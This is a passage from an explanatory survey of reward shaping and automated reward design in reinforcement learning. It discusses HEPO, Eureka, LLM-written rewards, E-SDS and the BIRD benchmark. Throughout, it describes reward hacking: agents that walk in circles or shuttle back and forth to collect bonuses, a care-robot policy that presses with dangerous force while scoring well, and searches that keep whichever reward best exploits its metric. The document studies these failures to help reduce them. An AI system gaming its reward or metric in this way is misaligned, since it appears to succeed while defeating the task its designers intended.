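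A learned reward can have the same faults as a hand-written one. *ARMS* (Abboud and Gal, 2026) learns a dense reward meant to rank runs in the same order as the sparse reward does. Under the paper's assumptions, a perfect match in ranking would preserve the game's Nash equilibria. But when groups of agents were trained to find paths across a grid and explored too little, they started moving back and forth, and the learned reward reinforced the cycle. The delivery robot's shuttling can therefore arise without a faulty hand-written bonus. More exploration reduced the problem.

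### A constraint on the heuristic

Lee, Hong and Agrawal (2025), in *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint*, argue that policy invariance is the wrong goal in practice, because keeping the best policy unchanged doesn't help an agent that never finds it. On difficult robot tasks, training on a heuristic reward alone typically produces better task results than training on the task reward alone. Their method, HEPO, uses the heuristic-trained policy as a minimum standard:

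maximise J(π) + H(π), subject to J(π) ≥ J(π_H)

J is the expected return under the task reward, H is the expected return under the heuristic reward, and π_H is a policy trained on the heuristic reward alone.

HEPO trains the two policies together, repeating four steps.

1. Each policy collects half of the new experience.
2. Both policies learn from all of it. π_H trains on the heuristic reward h, while π trains on (1 + α)r + h, where r is the task reward and α is a multiplier of at least 0.
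3. The algorithm estimates the gap in task return, J(π) − J(π_H).
4. It subtracts η times the gap from α, where η is a step size.

Suppose α is 0.5, η is 1, and π succeeds on 40% of attempts while π_H succeeds on 60%. The gap is −0.2, so α rises to 0.7, and the weight on the task reward rises from 1.5 to 1.7. If π later leads by 0.1, α falls to 0.6. Without this automatic adjustment, an engineer would have to find one weight by trial and error and keep it for the whole run.

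Lee and colleagues tested HEPO on nine tasks from the Isaac Gym robot simulator and 20 two-handed manipulation tasks, using the heavily engineered heuristic rewards that come with these benchmarks. HEPO had an estimated 62% chance of beating a policy trained on the heuristic alone, a modest but statistically significant advantage. None of the other methods, including a weighted sum of the task and heuristic rewards, beat the heuristic alone.

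Potential-based shaping did no better than the task reward alone. Lee and colleagues conclude that the guarantee of policy invariance rarely holds in practice, but a learner can fail to find the best policy even when the guarantee holds. The test also put shaping at a disadvantage because it used the heuristic reward itself as the potential. That reward was meant to be collected at every step, and it can depend on the action as well as the state, while the original theorem requires a potential that depends only on the state. A potential designed to estimate progress might have done better.

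### Heuristic rewards written in a hurry

Lee and colleagues also ran a test for reward tuning that used worse heuristics. They gave each of 12 graduate students, whose experience of machine learning and robotics varied, a short time to write a reward for a robot arm that opens a cabinet, train a policy, watch the result and revise the reward. Half the students used HEPO and half used ordinary PPO, so that the rewards wouldn't all suit one algorithm. The researchers then trained new policies on all 12 final rewards.

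In the table, a score of 1 means the policy performed as well as one trained on the benchmark's own heuristic reward. Each score is the average of the middle half of the runs.

| Method | Score | Chance of beating the heuristic alone |
|---|---|---|
| Heuristic reward alone, with PPO | 0.44 | 50% |
| Potential-based shaping | 0.00 | 22% |
| HuRL, which adjusts the heuristic's influence during training | 0.00 | 33% |
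| HEPO | 0.94 | 73% |

HEPO did significantly better than PPO on nine of the 12 rewards. Some students had chosen poor weights. One reward, for example, gave the penalty on the arm's actions a weight of 1, compared with 7.5 in the benchmark's version. Two students had given the distance term the wrong sign, so their functions rewarded the arm for moving away from the cabinet.

This study is some of the best evidence that a method can reduce the harm from careless reward design, though it covers a single task. The PPO agents never received the task reward, and the comparison left out a plain sum of the two rewards, so part of HEPO's advantage may come simply from having the task reward. The study measured the quality of the final policies, not the hours of tuning HEPO would save.

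Another reason to doubt that the constraint itself explains HEPO's benefit is that perfect learners would satisfy it automatically. Let π* be the policy with the highest J + H. It does at least as well as π_H on J + H, and π_H does at least as well as any policy on H, so π* must do at least as well as π_H on J. With perfect learners, HEPO would therefore find the same policy as adding the two rewards. Its benefit must come from helping imperfect learners, by raising the task reward's weight when they fall behind or by letting the two policies share experience.

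HEPO therefore can't fix a summed reward whose best policy is an exploit. With a halfway bonus of 2 and γ = 0.9, the delivery robot trained only on the bonus shuttles and delivers nothing, so HEPO requires a task return of only 0 or more. Shuttling meets that requirement and has a higher combined return than delivering, 6.91 compared with 5.19. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that HEPO isn't guaranteed to converge to the best policy for the task.

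### Language models that write reward code

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, used GPT-4 to write reward functions. They gave it a description of the task and the simulator's source code, with any existing reward removed. GPT-4 wrote 16 reward functions, and the system trained a policy on each and scored it with a task metric, F. The model then received the best reward function and a record of how the value of each of its terms had changed during training, and wrote 16 new versions. Each search lasted five rounds, and the researchers ran five searches per task, producing 400 candidate rewards for each task.

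Removing the record of individual reward terms lowered the average score across the nine Isaac Gym tasks by 28.6%. A single task score shows that a reward failed, but not, for example, whether one term stayed at zero throughout training.

Ma and colleagues report that Eureka outperformed expert-written rewards on 83% of 29 robot tasks. That figure appears to include ties, since in their detailed results they describe Eureka as equal or better on 24 of the 29. The learning algorithm's settings had been tuned for the experts' rewards, which gave those rewards some advantage. Eureka also had an advantage, because it tried 400 rewards and kept the one that scored best on the metric used in the comparison.

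Language models also write the same kinds of faulty rewards that people do. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) had models write shaping rewards for small grid worlds, including one where the agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. One generated reward for this task had the same flaw that made the bicycle ride in circles in 1998. It gave the agent 0.02 for every step forward, and the agent learned to walk in circles, completing the task about 5% of the time.

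Wang and colleagues then gave the model warnings about common faults and had it revise its rewards after short trial runs. The table shows how often agents succeeded, averaged over ten runs.

| Task | No shaping | First attempt | After revision | Hand-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key and door, larger grid | 2% | 58% | 98% | 100% |
| Corridor with a key | 12% | 31% | 87% | 29% |
| Crossing a gap in lava | 64% | 38% | 54% | 63% |
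| Four rooms | 27% | 20% | 23% | 18% |

Revision helped a great deal on the two tasks with a key, but on the other two, agents did better with no shaping. The gains may also have come more from the warnings than from the trial runs. When the researchers gave the model the same warnings before its first attempt, revision showed no statistically significant benefit in any of six comparisons across three language models and two tasks.

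To detect exploitation, their system flagged any agent with a high shaped reward and a success rate below 20%. But this check can also flag an agent that has started to follow good hints and hasn't yet finished the task. In a small test on the corridor task, success rose from 71% to 100% when the researchers removed the check. The check also needs a separate measure of success, and it wrongly flagged agents on running tasks, which have no clear point of success.

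In *E-SDS*, Yalcin, O'Hara and colleagues (2025) used a vision-language model, which can interpret images as well as text, to write rewards for a simulated humanoid on rough ground. They gave the model a video of the desired movement and statistics about the terrain. It wrote two rewards in each of three rounds, and the whole process took about 99 minutes per terrain. The resulting policy walked down stairs, while a policy trained on 13 hand-tuned reward terms stood still at the top.

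In Yalcin and colleagues' tables, their method reduced velocity error by 52% to 83% on three of the four terrains. On the stairs, the error fell only from 0.727 to 0.663, or about 9%, although they report the 52% to 83% range for all terrains. Also on the stairs, a search that used exploration as its only measure would have chosen a policy that had no information about the terrain and kept falling, because that policy scored 11.1 for exploration and the successful one scored 10.9. All of the tests were in simulation, and the vision-language model also scored the policies trained on its own rewards.

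### Comparing the reward-writing systems

These systems differ in so many ways that their published results are hard to compare. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* introduces BIRD, a benchmark that runs them in a common framework. It compares six systems, including Eureka. Five trained 40 policies per search, and the sixth used less compute. REvolve, which develops several groups of rewards in parallel instead of keeping one winner, did best overall, while the others mostly performed too similarly to rank.

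The four design choices that clearly helped, out of 30, were fairly simple:

- showing the language model its last four turns of work;
- summarising the feedback it receives;
- scoring each reward by task success;
- judging a reward by the point in training where the policy earned the most under it.

Neither general advice on reward engineering nor access to the simulator's source code showed a clear benefit. Revising the generated rewards didn't make them more like the benchmarks' hand-written ones. A generated reward's similarity to the hand-written one had almost no relationship to how well the trained policy did, so a designer can't check a generated reward by comparing it with a familiar one.

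The researchers combined several simple choices into two new systems, which ranked first and second. One of them, ERA-U, searches for a reward using a vision-language model's ratings of images of the agent instead of the benchmark's score. Its design still relied on a task metric, because the researchers chose it from 24 versions using benchmark scores on four tasks. ERA-U still ranked second when they left those tasks out, so the design seems to transfer.

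Two of the study's authors then rated 257 video clips without knowing which system had produced each one. They judged whether the robot had completed its task and whether it had moved as they expected. The finding that all nine high-scoring humanoid policies were unnatural came from these ratings, and frantic flailing is easy to tell from a normal walk.

A more serious failure involved a simulated care robot that was supposed to scratch a patient's itch. The policy scored well on the benchmark's hand-written reward, yet at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. It scored poorly on another reward in the same benchmark, which represents the patient's preferences and could have served as a warning, but the search didn't use that reward.

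Raters watching the clips could not reliably catch this kind of problem, because force is hard to see. Their judgments of task completion agreed well with the benchmark score on simple manipulation tasks (rank correlation 0.78), but much less on the care tasks (0.36) and the humanoid ones (0.26), where the score itself was also open to question.

For policies with high benchmark scores, the vision-language model's ratings differed from the score by about 0.42 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, while human ratings differed by about 0.23. The samples are small, so the difference is tentative. If it is real, automated judges are least accurate when a search has to choose between its best candidates. The model also scored clips in which the camera angle hid the outcome, and the researchers fixed this only after people had looked at the footage.

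### Searches that exploit their own metric

All of these methods move the risk of exploitation from the reward to the metric used to select it. If the metric has a flaw, an automatic search may be more likely to find it than an engineer, because the search tries more rewards. Suppose one candidate reward in 100 leads to a policy that exploits the metric and gets the top score. A search that tries 100 independent candidates then has about a 63% chance of finding at least one such reward.

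| Search | Rewards tried | Chance of at least one exploit |
|---|---|---|
| A typical participant in Booth and colleagues' study | 4 | 4% |
| One search in BIRD | 40 | 33% |
| Eureka's five searches | 400 | 98% |

A person who sees the exploit will probably reject it. An automatic search will keep it, because it has the highest score.

Each method depends on a person in a different place.

| Method | What a person supplies | How exploitation can return |
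|---|---|---|
| BiPaRS | A task reward and a hint | The learned weights guide the agent towards a flaw in the task reward |
| Success visitation matching | A signal for success | A false success makes the steps leading up to it look valuable |
| HEPO | A task reward and a heuristic reward | The heuristic policy fails at the task, so the minimum standard is too low |
| Eureka | A task description, a simulator and a metric | The search keeps the reward that best exploits the metric |
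| E-SDS | A video, a simulator and instructions for the model | The model misjudges the policies it scores |

In the boat race, if BiPaRS used the game's score as its task reward, it would learn weights that helped the boat find the lagoon sooner. If the task reward were instead the share of races finished, BiPaRS could learn to reduce the weight on hitting targets. Similarly, if a camera-based check counted a hand hovering in front of an object as a successful grasp, success visitation matching would start to reward the movements that put the hand there.

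A good metric must also be quick to measure. BIRD's searches on the humanoid tasks averaged about 24 hours on a high-end graphics card. In a recommender system where each live test lasts two months, five rounds would take ten months, even if all eight candidates in a round ran at once. During that time, most users would get recommendations trained on rewards that the search would later discard. Automatic search is therefore most practical for tasks that engineers can simulate, and less useful for tasks that are slowest to tune.

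Ma and colleagues concede that their metric may not fully match what people want, and that for some tasks no metric exists. They tried replacing the metric with a person, who watched a simulated humanoid learning to run and described in words what to change, and the language model revised the reward to match. When 20 people who hadn't worked on the project compared videos, a large majority preferred the revised runner to the one from Eureka's best automatic reward. The revised runner had a steadier gait but was a little slower, so it would have lost in a search that scored policies by speed.
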